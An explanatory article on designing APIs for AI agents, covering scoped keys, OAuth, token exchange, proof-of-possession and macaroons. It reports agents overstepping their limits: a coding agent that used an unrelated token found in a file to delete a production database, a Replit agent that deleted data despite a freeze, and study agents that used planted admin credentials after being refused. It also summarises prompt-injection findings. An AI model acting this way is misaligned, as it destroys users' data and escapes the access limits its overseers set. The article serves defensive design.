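# Designing APIs for safe use by automated agents: scoped credentials, usable errors and revocation

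## What changes when an agent calls an API

An application programming interface (API) is the set of operations that a service offers to other programs, such as charging a card or deleting a disk. The calling program sends a request to an endpoint, the network address where the service accepts calls, and attaches a credential, a secret or signed token that the service checks before acting. Most callers have been scripts, fixed lists of steps that a person wrote and could read in advance. An agent is a program built on a language model that chooses which calls to make to reach a goal. When the caller is an agent, some properties of the API matter more: how much a credential permits, how the service refuses a call, how fast an account holder can cancel a credential, and whether anyone can undo an operation.

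### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations and payments. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. The agent was the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It had a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes, separate from the production environment that serves customers.

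The company's founder described the steps the next day in a post on X (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, a disk attached to a service. It searched for a credential and found a token in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove custom domain names through Railway's command-line tool. The agent used it in a single request to an operation named volumeDelete, which deleted the volume holding the production database in nine seconds. Railway stored each volume's backups on the volume itself, so those were lost too, and the newest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old.

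The request succeeded because it passed the two checks an API ordinarily makes: authentication, which establishes who is calling, and authorization, which establishes what that caller may do. Crane's token was an API key, a long-lived credential that an account holder creates and gives to a program. It was also a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it, so Railway's servers could not tell the agent from Crane's own tools. The only remaining limit was the token's scope, which states what a credential may do and to which resources. Abdelwahab, a Railway engineer, gave the company's account of the incident in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token had account-wide scope, the broadest that Railway issues, and the API ran the deletion as it would have run one from a deployment script.

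That Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from PocketOS's customers, who had no record of their bookings, while Crane rebuilt reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover any data. Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" of all customer data in case of hardware failure, but the deletion had cascaded through its records and made the backups look unavailable. Once Crane reached Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on Sunday, the company restored the data within 30 minutes, Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

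Crane and Railway give different explanations for why the token could do so much. Crane wrote that nobody at PocketOS knew a token made for domain names could delete volumes, and that Railway gave no warning when he created it. He also wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root", with unlimited administrator rights. Abdelwahab answered that narrower tokens existed, down to one environment of one project, but conceded that "the flow didn't make it obvious which one to pick" and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work needed. Both are partly right. Railway's *Public API* documentation lists token types that differ by resource, so a customer can create one that works only in staging. But tokens created in the dashboard can't be limited by operation, so a customer can't create one there that can change production domains but not delete production volumes.

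### The 48-hour repair

Railway already had a safeguard that would have made the deletion harmless. Since August 2025, volumes deleted from its web dashboard had stayed recoverable for 48 hours (Railway, 2025), but the same deletion through the API took effect at once. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another customer lost a volume through the API and asked for help in a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026). A Railway employee replied that the recovery window covered only dashboard deletions and pointed to the documentation, which stated that the API call was permanent. The gap was therefore known and documented, but not visible to someone making the call.

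Railway closed this gap within a week. Its changelog of 1 May, *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026), announced that deletions through the API now also wait 48 hours. Abdelwahab said the company had also put a delay on deleting backups.

Crane had asked for something stronger, a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete, and suggested typing the volume's name or approving by text message. An agent can type a name, so only approval through a separate channel would meet his condition. A commentary published by O'Reilly objected that APIs exist for automation, and that anyone who wants a person to confirm each step has to build that around the API. A delay avoids much of this dispute, because unattended scripts keep working and the account holder still has time to notice. But a delay does not narrow the token's permissions, and it can also mislead a caller.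 In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, on Railway's forum, a customer, meirelon, described repeating a deletion many times because the success message did not mention the 48-hour delay and the volume was still on the list.

### Getting a credential without copying a key

Someone had created PocketOS's token by hand and saved it in a file. OAuth, an open standard for granting one program limited access to an account on another service, avoids that step. Its four roles are the user, the client, the authorization server and the API. Suppose a developer (the user) wants a monitoring service (the client) to read one project on Railway. The client sends the developer's browser to Railway's authorization server, which issues tokens, and asks for permission to view projects. The developer signs in, picks which projects to share and approves. The authorization server sends back a single-use code,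 which the client exchanges for an access token that expires after an hour. The client then presents this token to the API.

Before Railway (2026) introduced this OAuth flow in January, platforms that connected to it had to ask users to create a key with the right scope, copy it and paste it in. The OAuth access token is still a bearer token, so anyone who steals it could use it, but only for up to an hour and only on the projects the developer chose.

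Agents often reach an API through a tool layer, software that offers the API's functions as named tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used open protocol for offering these tools to agents. Railway runs an MCP server, and according to Railway's authentication guide, an agent's program connects to the server through OAuth, with no token saved in a file. The server offers a fixed set of tools, but this limits only the calls that pass through it. The PocketOS agent called the API directly with a key it had found, so Abdelwahab's argument that the fixed set means an agent cannot "go rogue" there is too strong. An agent that can reach such a key can bypass the tool layer.

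### Least privilege and complete mediation

In 1975, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated two principles that still guide most thinking about access. Least privilege means that every program and user should work with the smallest set of permissions the job requires. Complete mediation means that the system should check every access to every object against the caller's authority.

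PocketOS's token violated least privilege because it was meant for work on domain names but could also destroy databases. Railway formally satisfied complete mediation, since its servers checked the request and found a valid token whose authority covered the volume. But a check can refuse only what the credential does not allow, so it gives little protection when the credential allows everything.

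Intending a credential for a narrow purpose also gives no protection if the servers do not enforce that purpose. In October 2026 an attacker partly escaped the isolation around a customer build on Railway and took a credential that the build servers used. Railway had meant it only for completing builds, but an internal scheduling system treated its holder as a trusted client. The attacker used it to read parts of other builds' histories, including some of their secrets (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026, in *Incident Report*). In both incidents, the people who created the credential had a purpose in mind for it that the systems did not enforce.

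### How an agent differs from a script

If a script had carried Crane's token, it would have updated domain names for years without touching a volume, because no line of its code made that call. A reviewer could have confirmed by reading the code that the token's extra authority would go unused. In conventional systems, the program fixes the sequence of calls, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, notes. An agent assembles its sequence while it runs. Two routes to the same goal may touch different resources, and permission for one may not cover the other. Whoever gives an agent a credential therefore has to assume that it may use any of the authority granted, including parts the task doesn't require.

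An agent may also use credentials nobody gave it. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) planted an administrator's credential in an application table and gave the agents an identity with restricted rights. Qwen3.5-9B used the credential in 20 of the 70 trials in which it found it, and Gemma-4-12B did so in 4 of 34. The agents mostly used it after the database had refused a call, and mostly to make a change that their own identity did not allow, which is close to what happened at PocketOS. The models were small, and the count was not part of the planned analysis. In the one task designed to tempt the agents, they never found the credential and instead guessed at administrator identities, without success. The rates are weak evidence about stronger models, but the behaviour clearly does not require an attacker or an unusual prompt.

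An agent may also misread what a resource is. After the deletion, Crane asked the agent for an explanation, and it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane called this a confession, but it is weak evidence of what went on in the model, since a language model writes such an account afterwards and on request. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. They rebuilt reported incidents offline, each with a matched control that lacked only the hazard blamed in the report, and ran five current models on both. The models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard, and in at most 1% of sessions without it.

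In one of the rebuilt incidents, from July 2025, an agent of the coding platform Replit deleted a production database. In the replication, the software's tests ran against the same database as the live site, so an agent that ran them to check its own repair wiped the live records. Current models made this mistake in about half of the sessions. Wang and colleagues examined 164 harmful sessions of two models across their replications. In 64 of them, the agent had already read output that showed the hazard, but it never mentioned the hazard in its own text before acting. A person might have hesitated over the word "production" or noticed the mistake halfway, but nine seconds leaves little time to reconsider.

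Text that an agent reads can also steer it. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, so a sentence in an email or web page can act as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It accounts for 76 of the 89 demonstrated attacks in the catalogue that Wang and colleagues compiled, but only 2 of the 72 incidents that caused harm in actual use. Sixty-two of those 72 incidents involved no attacker. The most common causes were an action on the wrong target and authority that nothing checked. Attacks may become more common in actual use, and some current models still follow planted instructions fairly often, but the evidence so far suggests that agents doing their ordinary work pose a greater risk to an API than attackers do.

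### Why instructions do not replace a check

Crane's project configuration at PocketOS contained explicit safety instructions for the agent, and Cursor's own instructions to the model forbade destructive commands that the user had not requested. Fortune (2025) reported that a Replit user had declared a freeze on all changes before the agent deleted data on more than 1,200 executives. Crane concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing", and that enforcement has to happen in the API and its token system.

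Instructions do have an effect, sometimes a large one. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the same harmless tasks with and without a statement in the prompt of what it was allowed to touch. The agent went beyond its task in 17.1% of runs without the statement and in none with it. But someone has to know the boundary in advance and write it down for each task, and nobody at PocketOS had reason to mention volumes in a task about something else. A general rule helps much less when a hazard is already in the agent's path. Wang and colleagues took the replications that each model had failed most often and repeated the relevant rule in the user's message, which only reduced harm from 85% to 98% of sessions to between 67% and 80%. A note after each tool's output that named the hazard and its consequence worked better, cutting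 harm to 1 session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, though harm still occurred in up to 62% of sessions with other models.

For the models that were most easily led, checks outside the model prevented more harm than instructions or labels did. With only instructions or labels as defences, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash caused harm in about a quarter of sessions. With checks in the tool layer, such as scoped credentials and spending caps, each caused harm in 5 of 144. The defences were tested on different sets of incidents, so this comparison is rough. When Wang and colleagues varied the replications to get around the tool-layer checks, harm rose to 30 of 69 sessions for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mainly because the checks matched the form of an action, such as a listed path, and the variant reached the same result in another form. The equivalent mistake in an API would be to block one spelling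 of a deletion command but leave the token with the right to delete. If Railway had issued Crane a token without that right, its servers would have refused the call on 24 April regardless of what the agent had read, guessed or been told.

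## What a scoped key may do and how the API checks it

To decide whether to allow a call made with a scoped key, the server compares what the key permits with what the operation requires, and usually also checks the role of the key's owner. Any of these three can change without the others, so an account holder who looks at only one can easily misjudge what the key can do.

### One request, step by step

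Supabase hosts databases, and its Management API lets programs administer them. The API's keys belong to individual users and are called personal access tokens, a term several other companies also use. Supabase's guide *Personal Access Tokens* includes an example that anyone with an account can run. The user creates a token for one project with a single permission, read-only access to project settings. A program then uses the token to request the project's details, which the server returns. When the program requests the project's TypeScript types, which describe the database's tables for use in code, the server refuses with HTTP status 403.

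Five steps produce these results, in whatever order the servers run them:

1. The server looks up the token and finds the account it belongs to.
2. It reads the token's grant, meaning the projects and permissions that the user chose when creating it.
3. It reads the user's current role in the organization that holds the project.
4. It looks up what the endpoint requires. Project details require read access to project settings, and TypeScript types require read access to the database.
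5. It allows the call only if the grant and the role both include the required permission on that project.

The server returned the 403 because the grant lacked the database permission. The user's role was not the cause, since every role in an organization, including Read-Only, can make both calls.

Supabase also still issues full-access tokens, which its dashboard marks "Legacy". Such a token covers whatever its owner can reach at the time of each call, including organizations the owner joins later and projects created after the token. A token made last year to try out a test project may now give access to a production database.

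Supabase (2026) offered only unscoped tokens until 10 August, when it began rolling out scoped ones to a small group of users. Every older token keeps working until it expires or its owner deletes it. Other services made the same change only a little earlier. GitHub (2022), the code hosting company, introduced narrower tokens because the existing ones gave access to every repository and organization their owner could access. Until April 2024, a token at the cloud company DigitalOcean could either read everything a team had or read and write all of it. *Permissions*, the payment company Paddle's guide to its keys, notes that keys created before 6 May 2025 remain unlimited. Old keys, which are the most likely to be in a forgotten file where an agent might find them, therefore often have the broadest access.

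### The owner's role sets the ceiling

GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* states that a token can do only what its owner can do, and is further limited by the permissions granted to it. In its example, a token has the admin:org scope, which covers administering an organization. The token gives no administrative access if its owner does not own the organization.

Let G be the permissions in the grant and R(t) the permissions that the owner's role includes at time t. The token's effective authority, meaning what it can do at time t, is the intersection G ∩ R(t). Suppose a grant lists reading code, writing code and managing members, while the owner's role covers reading code, writing code and deleting repositories. The token can read and write code. It can't manage members, because the owner can't, and it can't delete repositories, because the grant doesn't include that.

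The rule prevents people from gaining extra access by issuing themselves a token with more permissions than their role has. Demoting a user also weakens all of that user's tokens at once, without anyone having to find them. Supabase notes that a permission on a token has no effect if the owner's role lacks it. But it follows from the rule that the permission will start to work if the owner is later promoted to a role that has it, even though nobody has changed the token. Anyone reviewing a key should therefore check which permissions it was granted, not just which ones work today.

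The service's own rules can further limit what a key may do. On GitHub, an organization can require its administrators to approve each fine-grained token. Until they approve it, the token can read only public resources. But every fine-grained token can read all public repositories, whichever ones its owner selected.

Some keys belong to an organization's account or workspace instead of a person. Cloudflare, which runs a network that protects and speeds up websites, issues account-owned tokens. Roboflow, a platform for building image-recognition models, issues keys that belong to a shared workspace. According to Roboflow's *API Key Management API*, the servers check a user's role only when the caller presents an OAuth token that acts for that user. With an ordinary workspace key, the grant alone determines what the caller may do. Such a key suits a production system that must keep running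 when an employee leaves, but if the grant is too broad, no owner's role limits it.

### What a scope can limit

A scope can limit a key by operation, resource, duration or condition. A condition might set the network address a call must come from or the maximum payment amount. Most services support only some of these limits.

Railway limits its dashboard tokens by resource only. Abdelwahab orders four levels of access from broadest to narrowest. An account token reaches every workspace the user belongs to, a workspace token reaches one workspace, and a project token reaches one project or a single environment within it. The fourth level, OAuth, does not really fit this order, because an OAuth token may reach as much as a project token does, or more.

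Cloudflare treats operation and resource as separate choices. *Securing non-human identities*, by Hutchings, Bouhmad and Varley, describes a policy with three parts. The principal is the person, token or agent that receives access, the role determines which actions it may take, and the scope determines which resources it may act on, a narrower meaning of "scope" than usual. The scope can be a whole account or one zone, which is a domain with its settings. For some products it can be a single resource, such as one application behind Cloudflare's login system. A principal without a policy can authenticate but can't do anything. Cloudflare still has an older key with full access to everything its user can reach.

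At Stripe, a payment company, the default secret key can create charges, issue refunds and trigger payouts. Stripe's *Restricted API keys* recommends using a restricted key instead, especially for an AI agent. The account holder sets the key's permission for each kind of object, such as customers or disputes, to None, Read or Write, and None is the default. Each permission covers all objects of that kind, so a key that can read one customer can read them all.

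GitHub's fine-grained tokens limit what their holder can do, to which resources and for how long. Each token works on one user's or organization's resources, in all or selected repositories. It has separate read, write or admin levels for things such as code or workflow files. A token can last from 1 to 366 days, or indefinitely if the organization allows it.

| Credential | Limit on operations | Limit on resources |
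|---|---|---|
| Railway dashboard token | None | Account, workspace, project or environment |
| Cloudflare API token | Role | Account, zone or, for some products, one resource |
| Stripe restricted key | None, read or write for each kind of object | None within a kind of object |
| GitHub fine-grained token | Read, write or admin for each permission | One owner's repositories, all or selected |
| Supabase scoped token | Read or read-write for each permission | Selected organizations and projects |

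A good permission system helps only if people use it, and the easiest option often bypasses it, as happened at Railway. Supabase's command-line tool has the same problem. Its ordinary browser login creates a token with full access, and a user who wants a scoped token has to create it in the dashboard and supply it separately. Other services could copy GitHub's remedy, which lets a tool's developer publish a link that opens the token form with the right permissions already filled in. The form also sets the expiry to 30 days unless the link specifies another.

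People also go back to broad keys when scoped keys can't do what they need. GitHub's fine-grained tokens can't work with several organizations at once or call the interface that reports test results, so anyone who needs these has to use a classic token that gives access to everything. When Supabase launched its scoped tokens, they did not work with its tool layer for agents, and Supabase told customers who needed that layer to create a full-access token. Customers had to do this for a few months, but the documentation now lists the scoped permission that each tool requires.

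### Scopes that are too coarse or too fine

Services usually group several operations under one permission, and some of them may be far more dangerous than the task requires. In Stripe's *API permissions reference*, creating, updating and deleting a customer all require customer_write, so an agent that corrects postal addresses can also delete customers. A key that drafts invoices needs invoice_write, which also lets it send, void and pay them. On Supabase, write access to project settings covers both updating and deleting a project. Someone using these services can't grant an agent only the harmless operations in such a group, just as Crane could not at Railway.

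OAuth permissions for consumer services have similar problems. *OAuthHub* (2026) examined 11 randomly selected apps by creating test accounts and watching what data the apps received. WordPress, which needed pictures to attach to posts, and Lenovo's digital picture frame both asked for access to a user's whole Google Photos library, although a particular album would have been enough. Doodle, a scheduling service, received the titles and descriptions of calendar events but displayed only when the user was free. The sample is small, and the researchers could not inspect most apps' servers, but they could see the mismatch between access and need from the browser.

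Splitting permissions more finely makes them harder to grant correctly. A token needs eight read permissions to call the Supabase endpoint that returns a project's configuration, covering the database, its settings, encrypted connections, network restrictions, logins, the data interface, live updates and file storage. A person who selects them by hand will probably miss some, and may then give up and create a full-access token.

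A permission system can divide access too finely in some places and still grant too much in others. The token needs eight permissions to read the configuration, and one of them, read access to the database, also lets it run queries. An agent that only needs to know how a project is set up can therefore read the records of the project's customers. The TypeScript example has the same flaw, since the permission that produces a description of the tables also gives access to their contents.

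A "read-only" label can also make a permission seem safer than it is. A token with two of Supabase's read permissions can retrieve a project's secret API keys. The command that links a local folder to a project requires both permissions, so a token issued for this routine step can obtain those keys, and anyone who uses them is no longer limited by the token's scope. The risk of granting a read permission therefore depends more on what the caller could do with the returned data than on whether the call changes anything.

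### Keys that can create keys

Some write permissions let a key create new credentials or assign roles. On Supabase, a token with write access to API keys can create project keys, and one with write access to organization settings can assign roles to members. If the token's owner can assign roles, an agent with this second permission could give another account a powerful role, and the token's limits would not apply to that account. Stripe has a permission for creating ephemeral keys, which are short-lived credentials. Each of these permissions is listed as a single item, but its effect depends on what the new credential or role can do.

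Under Roboflow's "Privilege Subset Rules", a key can create another key only with permissions it already has, and only for project folders it can already access. The same rule applies when the new key creates keys, so no key in the chain can have more access than the first. If the caller uses a user's OAuth token, the server also checks that the user's role allows what the new key would do. The server returns a 403 when a request exceeds these limits.

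The rule has to cover every operation that grants access. Roboflow applies it to changing a key's permissions and to rotation, which retires a key and gives the caller the secret of a new one. Without the check, a weak key with the right to rotate others could rotate the strongest key in the workspace and receive its replacement. Roboflow therefore requires the caller to have at least the permissions and folder access of the key it rotates.

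However, a subset rule still allows a caller to grant all of its own permissions. If a request to Roboflow omits the permissions, the new key receives all of the caller's, so an agent with a full-access key creates another full-access key by default. Choosing the permissions requires the Advanced API Keys feature, and on plans without it, a program can create keys only with the same access as its own. The rule also does not limit the number of keys. If a key has permission to create keys, an agent can use it to make others with the same access. Roboflow's revocation call revokes only one key at a time, so an account holder who cancels the original has to look for copies too.

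A service can also prevent agents from creating keys. Stripe asks for a second authentication factor when someone creates a restricted key in its dashboard, so an agent without access to that factor can't complete the step. Roboflow instead lets agents create keys, so that nobody has to copy them by hand. An account holder can mark a key as protected, which stops anyone from changing its permissions, and only a person in the dashboard can remove the protection.

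### Routes that the scope does not cover

A token's scope limits only the calls made with that token. Supabase's databases also accept direct connections with a password, and the token's permissions don't limit commands sent that way. If an agent has a carefully scoped token but the database password is stored in the same environment, the password determines what the agent can do with the data.

A permission can even open such a route. For example, write access to database configuration includes the operation that changes the database password. An agent with only this permission could set a new password and connect with it, if the network allowed the connection. Anyone who reviews a grant needs to check what each permission makes possible, because the list of permissions does not show these consequences.

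### Limits that a scope name cannot express

An OAuth scope is a short name for a type of access, such as reading a profile. Scopes work well for broad and permanent categories, but they can't express "pay 45 euros to this merchant" without a new name for every amount and merchant. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023), a standard usually known as RFC 9396, adds a field called authorization_details in which the client describes the access it is requesting as structured data. Its main example is a payment of €123.50 to a named merchant's account.

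That example fixes one exact amount. For a payment cap, the designer of the payment API has to define a suitable field, which the standard allows. The type and the field maxAmount below are invented for illustration:

```json
{
  "type": "capped_payment",
  "locations": ["https://pay.example/v1"],
  "creditorName": "Merchant A",
  "maxAmount": {"currency": "EUR", "amount": "200.00"}
}
```

The client sends this object to the authorization server, which shows the user the merchant and the limit and asks for consent. If the user agrees, the server issues an access token and gives the payment API the approved details, either in the token itself or when the API queries the server about the token. The consent screen alone doesn't enforce those details, so the payment API has to check each payment against them and refuse one of €250 or one to a different merchant.

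The authorization server must reject an object with a field it does not recognize, so a client that misspells maxAmount gets an error instead of a token with no limit. But the standard leaves the meaning of the limit to the API, and a cap on each payment is much weaker than a cap on the total. An agent with a limit of €200 per payment could pay €150 a hundred times. To limit the total, the API has to keep a running sum for each token or each approval, including payments still in progress.

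The standard's general-purpose fields can also grant more than a client intends, because a single object requests every combination of the values in its fields. A client that lists the actions "read" and "write" with the data types "contacts" and "photos" in one object requests all four combinations. If it only needs to read contacts and write photos, it has to send two objects, since values in separate objects are not combined.

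Lodderstedt and colleagues also show a sample token that records the user's role for the account being charged, "owner", for the payment API to use in its decision. This applies the intersection rule again, but to a role copied when the server issued the token. If the user loses the role a minute later, an API that relies on the copy will keep accepting payments until the token expires. Either the API must look up the current role, or tokens must expire soon enough that the delay doesn't matter.

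A client also needs to know what to put in the object. An authorization server can publish the names of the types it supports, but the standard does not provide a way to describe their fields. The draft *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes one, so that clients would not need a separate agreement with each API. Until something like this is in use, an agent using an unfamiliar API can't reliably work out how to ask for less access.

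*Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that the problem is structural for agents and that no refinement of scopes will solve it. A scope covers a type of operation, such as sending a payment, while a user's task implies an operation with particular values, some of which may come from another server. If the task is "pay this month's hosting bill", the amount is unknown until the agent has read the bill. The argument is right about scope names but less convincing for structured details, which can contain any value the user knows when approving them, though not one the agent discovers halfway through the task. A cap is useful then, because the user can limit the loss without knowing the amount.

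### How much authority goes unused

Measurements suggest that people routinely grant a program many more permissions than it uses. In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) studied 789 open-source applications for AWS Lambda, Amazon's service for running small functions on demand. Each application's configuration lists the permissions its functions have. The researchers used software to trace the calls that the code makes to Amazon's services, determine which permissions those calls need, and compare them with the list.

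The median application had nine permissions and needed one, and 47.7% of applications had more than they needed. The average application had 683 and needed 2.4, mostly because a minority used a wildcard, a symbol that stands for every operation of a service, or of all services. Applications with a wildcard had 2,878 permissions on average, against 15 for the rest. Ninety-three applications had permissions that can lead to greater power, such as taking on another role, but only 19 needed them.

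The developers restricted operations more carefully than resources. Of the 789 applications, 184 used wildcards for operations and 630 used wildcards for resources. In 354 of those 630, some operation could apply to any resource in the account. Most applications (699) also used one list of permissions for all their functions, so each function had every permission that any of them needed.

The study probably overstates the excess somewhat, because its software can't detect calls that pass through certain third-party libraries and may count a necessary permission as surplus. Yeboah-Duako and Datta tested this by running functions from a few applications with the reduced permissions, and one function broke for this reason. Deployment problems prevented many of the other tests. The sample consists of public projects on GitHub, so companies' private systems may have more or less excess.

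People hold far more unused authority than programs do. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), written with the data security company Cyera, covers 2.4 million workers with 3.6 billion permissions, about 1,500 each. Over 90 days, the workers used 4% of these permissions, and 31% of workers could modify or delete sensitive data. The study did not measure API keys, but under the intersection rule, the owner's permissions are the upper limit on what a key can do. An agent with a full-access token gets all of its owner's permissions, including the unused ones, which made up 96% of the total in this study.

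The 4% is a rough figure. Oso counts a permission as used if the worker exercised it even once, on a single record, which makes use look higher than a count of individual records would. But many of the accounts seem to have been idle, which lowers the figure. According to SecurityBuzz's *Why Enterprise Permissions Are AI's Most Dangerous Inheritance*, workers who did anything at all used 17% of their permissions. Some permissions are also needed only once a year, and a 90-day window would count them as unused. Oso sells software for controlling agents' permissions, so it has an interest in a dramatic figure, but even at 17%, active workers left 83% of their permissions unused.

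Stripe describes a way to reduce a key's excess permissions. The account holder runs the application with a test key, lists the successful calls in the request log, and removes every permission that none of them needed. For a script, a thorough test identifies nearly all the necessary permissions, because the script will keep making the same kinds of call. An agent may make different calls to reach the same goal, so its log shows only what earlier tasks required. Trimming its key this way still removes unused permissions, but the API will eventually refuse a call that the agent legitimately needs.

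## Credentials for one user, one agent and one task

Suppose Ana asks an agent to check last month's invoices and lets it use her own access token. The invoice service identifies every call the agent makes as Ana's, so it applies her permissions and logs her name. It can't let Ana delete invoices while blocking the agent from doing so. If an invoice is deleted, the log won't show whether Ana or the agent did it.

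Agents often work this way, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards. The paper recommends delegation instead, where the agent acts for the user under a credential that names both. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and found few documented deployments that could reliably trace every consequential action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and let the person contest it later.

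### Exchanging one token for another

OAuth already has a way to issue such a credential. In token exchange, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues define in *RFC 8693*, a program gives the authorization server one token and receives another. To act for Ana, the agent's program sends two tokens: a subject token, which represents Ana, and an actor token, which represents the agent. It also states which service it wants to call and what scope it needs. The server validates both tokens and applies its own policy on who may act for whom. Ana's token can include a field, may_act, that names the agent she allows to act for her. The server then issues a token with contents like these, invented for illustration:

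```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.example",
  "sub": "ana@example.com",
  "act": {"sub": "invoice-agent"},
  "aud": "https://invoices.example",
  "scope": "invoices.read",
  "exp": 1796479800
}
```

The "sub" field (subject) names the user, and "act" (actor) names the agent. The "aud" field (audience) names the only service that should accept the token, and "exp" gives the expiry time in seconds since 1970. The authorization server signs the token, so the agent can't edit it. The invoice service can now log both names, and it can let Ana delete invoices but refuse the same request from an agent acting for her. It should still apply the intersection rule, since Ana can't delegate permissions her role doesn't include.

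The actor token is optional. Without it, the server can only issue a token that identifies Ana alone, which Jones and colleagues call impersonation. A company can therefore adopt token exchange and still have logs that don't mention the agent.

The exchange also achieves little if the agent keeps Ana's original token and that token works at the invoice service, because the agent can use it instead. One solution is to make the original token usable only for the exchange, as in one of the standard's examples, where the subject token's audience is the authorization server. Another is to keep Ana's token in a separate program that performs the exchange for the agent.

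If the invoice agent passes part of the job to a helper agent, the helper can exchange the token again. The new token names the helper in "act" and puts the invoice agent in a second "act" inside the first. Under the standard, the API must base its decision only on the current actor and the token's top-level fields. The earlier names are only informational, so even if the API's operator distrusts the invoice agent, the API can't refuse the helper's call for that reason. The chain may also contain more names than there are parties, because an agent that exchanges a token twice, once to change the audience and once to reduce the scope, may appear twice.

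### Limits on a stolen or misdirected token

An exchanged token is usually a bearer token, and a short life limits how long a thief can use it. One example token in RFC 8693 lasts a minute. If the token that the PocketOS agent found in a file had been this short-lived, it would have expired long before the agent found it. But that agent needed only nine seconds to delete the volume, so a short life doesn't help when someone misuses a token immediately. It also gives little protection if the agent's program stores the token beside a refresh token, a longer-lived credential used to obtain new access tokens.

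A token's audience limits which APIs should accept it. Under RFC 8707, an OAuth standard from 2020, a client names the API it wants to call when it requests a token, and the authorization server can restrict the token to that API. Suppose the agent also has a token for a calendar service. If someone who runs that service tries the token on Ana's invoices, the invoice service rejects it because the audience is wrong. But if the agent sends its invoice token to the calendar service by mistake, the same person can use it to access the invoices. The restriction also depends on every API checking the audience, and tool layers that forward tokens can defeat it.

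A token with several audiences restricts an agent less than a token with one. Jones and colleagues define a request for several scopes at several services as a request for every scope at every service. If an agent needs to read invoices and write calendar entries, and both services use the scope names "read" and "write", a single token would also let it write invoices. The agent's program should request a separate token for each service.

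Neither limit stops a thief who uses the token promptly and at the right service. DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession and defined in RFC 9449, can stop this thief by tying the token to a key:

1. The agent's program creates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key.
2. It sends the public key when it requests a token, and the authorization server writes a fingerprint of that key into the token.
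3. With each call, the program sends a short statement signed with the private key. The statement covers the HTTP method, the address, the time and a hash of the token.
4. The API checks the signature and compares the key with the fingerprint in the token.

Someone who copies the token from a log can't produce a new signed statement without the private key. If the token and key are in the same folder, though, someone who copies one is likely to copy the other. The signature also doesn't cover the body of the request, so a program that relays the call could change a payment amount without invalidating the signature.

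All these limits protect against misuse of a token by someone who shouldn't have it. An agent that misreads its task or follows a planted instruction still has an unexpired token with the right audience and can use the right key, so only a narrower scope limits the harm it can do.

### Narrowing a token without asking the server

An agent may need to give a helper less access than it has. With token exchange, the agent has to ask the authorization server for a narrower token. In 2014, Birgisson and colleagues at Google proposed an alternative called a macaroon, a token that any holder can narrow without contacting a server.

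Macaroons rely on HMAC, a function that takes a secret key and a message and produces a short code. Anyone with the key can recompute the code, but working back from the code to the key is infeasible. The service that creates a macaroon holds a secret root key, K. It gives the macaroon an identifier, id, and computes the first code as s0 = HMAC(K, id). Each time someone adds a restriction, the previous code becomes the key for the next one: s(i) = HMAC(s(i-1), restriction i).

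Suppose the invoice service has given the agent a macaroon for Ana's invoices, consisting of id and s0. At 14:00 the agent wants a helper to look up some totals, for which it needs ten minutes of read-only access. The agent computes two more codes:

```text
s0 = HMAC(K,  id)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "operation = read")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "time < 14:10")
```

It gives the helper the identifier, the text of both restrictions and s2, but not s0 or s1. The helper sends all of this with its call. The invoice service starts from K, computes the three codes in order and compares the last with the s2 it received. If they match, it checks that the request is a read and that the time on its own clock is before 14:10.

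If the helper deletes the time restriction, the service computes s1, which doesn't match the s2 that the helper sends. The helper would have to send s1 instead, but s1 was the key used to compute s2, and the helper can't recover a key from a code. To delete the read-only restriction and keep the time limit, it would need HMAC(s0, "time < 14:10"), which it can't compute without s0. It can add "time < 15:00" because it can compute s3 from s2, but the service enforces every restriction, so the macaroon still expires at 14:10.

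This guarantee covers only what the helper receives. If the helper can read the agent's memory or files, it can take s0 and ignore the restrictions. A macaroon is also a bearer token, so the helper can pass it on to anyone, with its remaining permissions. The service must refuse any call with a restriction it doesn't understand, or a misspelled limit would have no effect. Every service that checks macaroons in this way needs K, which also lets it create new ones. The scheme therefore suits a single service better than a group of companies that don't trust each other.

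The chain also does not specify how the agent should choose the restrictions. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, CAPMAS, that selects a scope based on the meaning of the task and then passes it on in macaroons. The macaroons reliably prevent other agents from widening the scope, but they also pass on any mistake in the selection.

### Choosing the scope for a task

Companies have usually granted permissions by role, because nobody could work out a new set for each task a person did. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents remove this obstacle, since an agent's task arrives as text from which software can compute the permissions. The software can still grant authority the agent doesn't need or withhold permissions it needs to finish.

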